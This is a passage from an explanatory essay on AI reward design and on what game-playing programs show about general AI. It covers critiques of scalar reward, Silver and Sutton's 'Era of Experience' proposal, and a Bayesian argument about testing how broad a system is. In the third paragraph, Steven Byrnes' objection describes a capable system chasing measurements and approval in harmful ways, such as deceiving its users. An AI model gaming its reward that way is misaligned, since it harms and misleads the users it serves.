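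Peter Vamplew and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single number represents conflicting aims poorly. David Abel and colleagues, who included two of the four people behind the original proposal, had also proved that some simple tasks can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the present situation and action. For example, we might want a robot on a grid to pick any direction and keep going that way. If always going north and always going east both earn the most possible, then north and east must be equally good choices in every square, so a robot that zigzags between them would earn just as much. We can fix this by including the last move in the description of the situation, but only if we notice the problem.

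Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI trained on human data can't go far beyond what people know, and that future systems will learn mostly from their own experience. One of their main examples was AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more. For tasks in the wider world, they suggested rewards based on measurements, such as heart rate or exam results, and guided by user feedback.

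Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, objected that a capable system trained this way might pursue the measurements and the approval in ways that harm people, such as deceiving its users. This problem hardly arises in chess, because winning under the rules is exactly what the developers want. AlphaProof also supports the proposal less than it seems to, because Lean can easily check 100 million proofs, and no comparable way to check medical treatments exists.

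### The opposite mistake

The narrowness of chess programs is no evidence that AI in general is narrow, although critics of the argument from games sometimes treat it as evidence. Deep Blue couldn't talk about poetry because its engineers had built it only to play chess. It would have been just as narrow whether or not other people could build a broad system thirty years later. Its narrowness therefore has a Bayes factor of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether GPT-6.2 Astra is narrow.

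To find out how broad a system is, we have to test that same system on many different tasks. Weak evidence from each test can then add up. Suppose a broad system is only 1.5 times as likely as a narrow one to pass any one of ten unrelated tests. If the results are independent, passing all ten multiplies the odds that a system is broad by 1.5^10, or about 58. Ten specialist programs that each pass one test don't provide this combined evidence about any one program.

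Aaronson thinks AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge. Davis said Deep Blue could not answer questions such as whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one. A general-purpose model would lose to a chess program on a phone, but it can explain why the bishop can't do this and then talk about poetry, as Hofstadter imagined.
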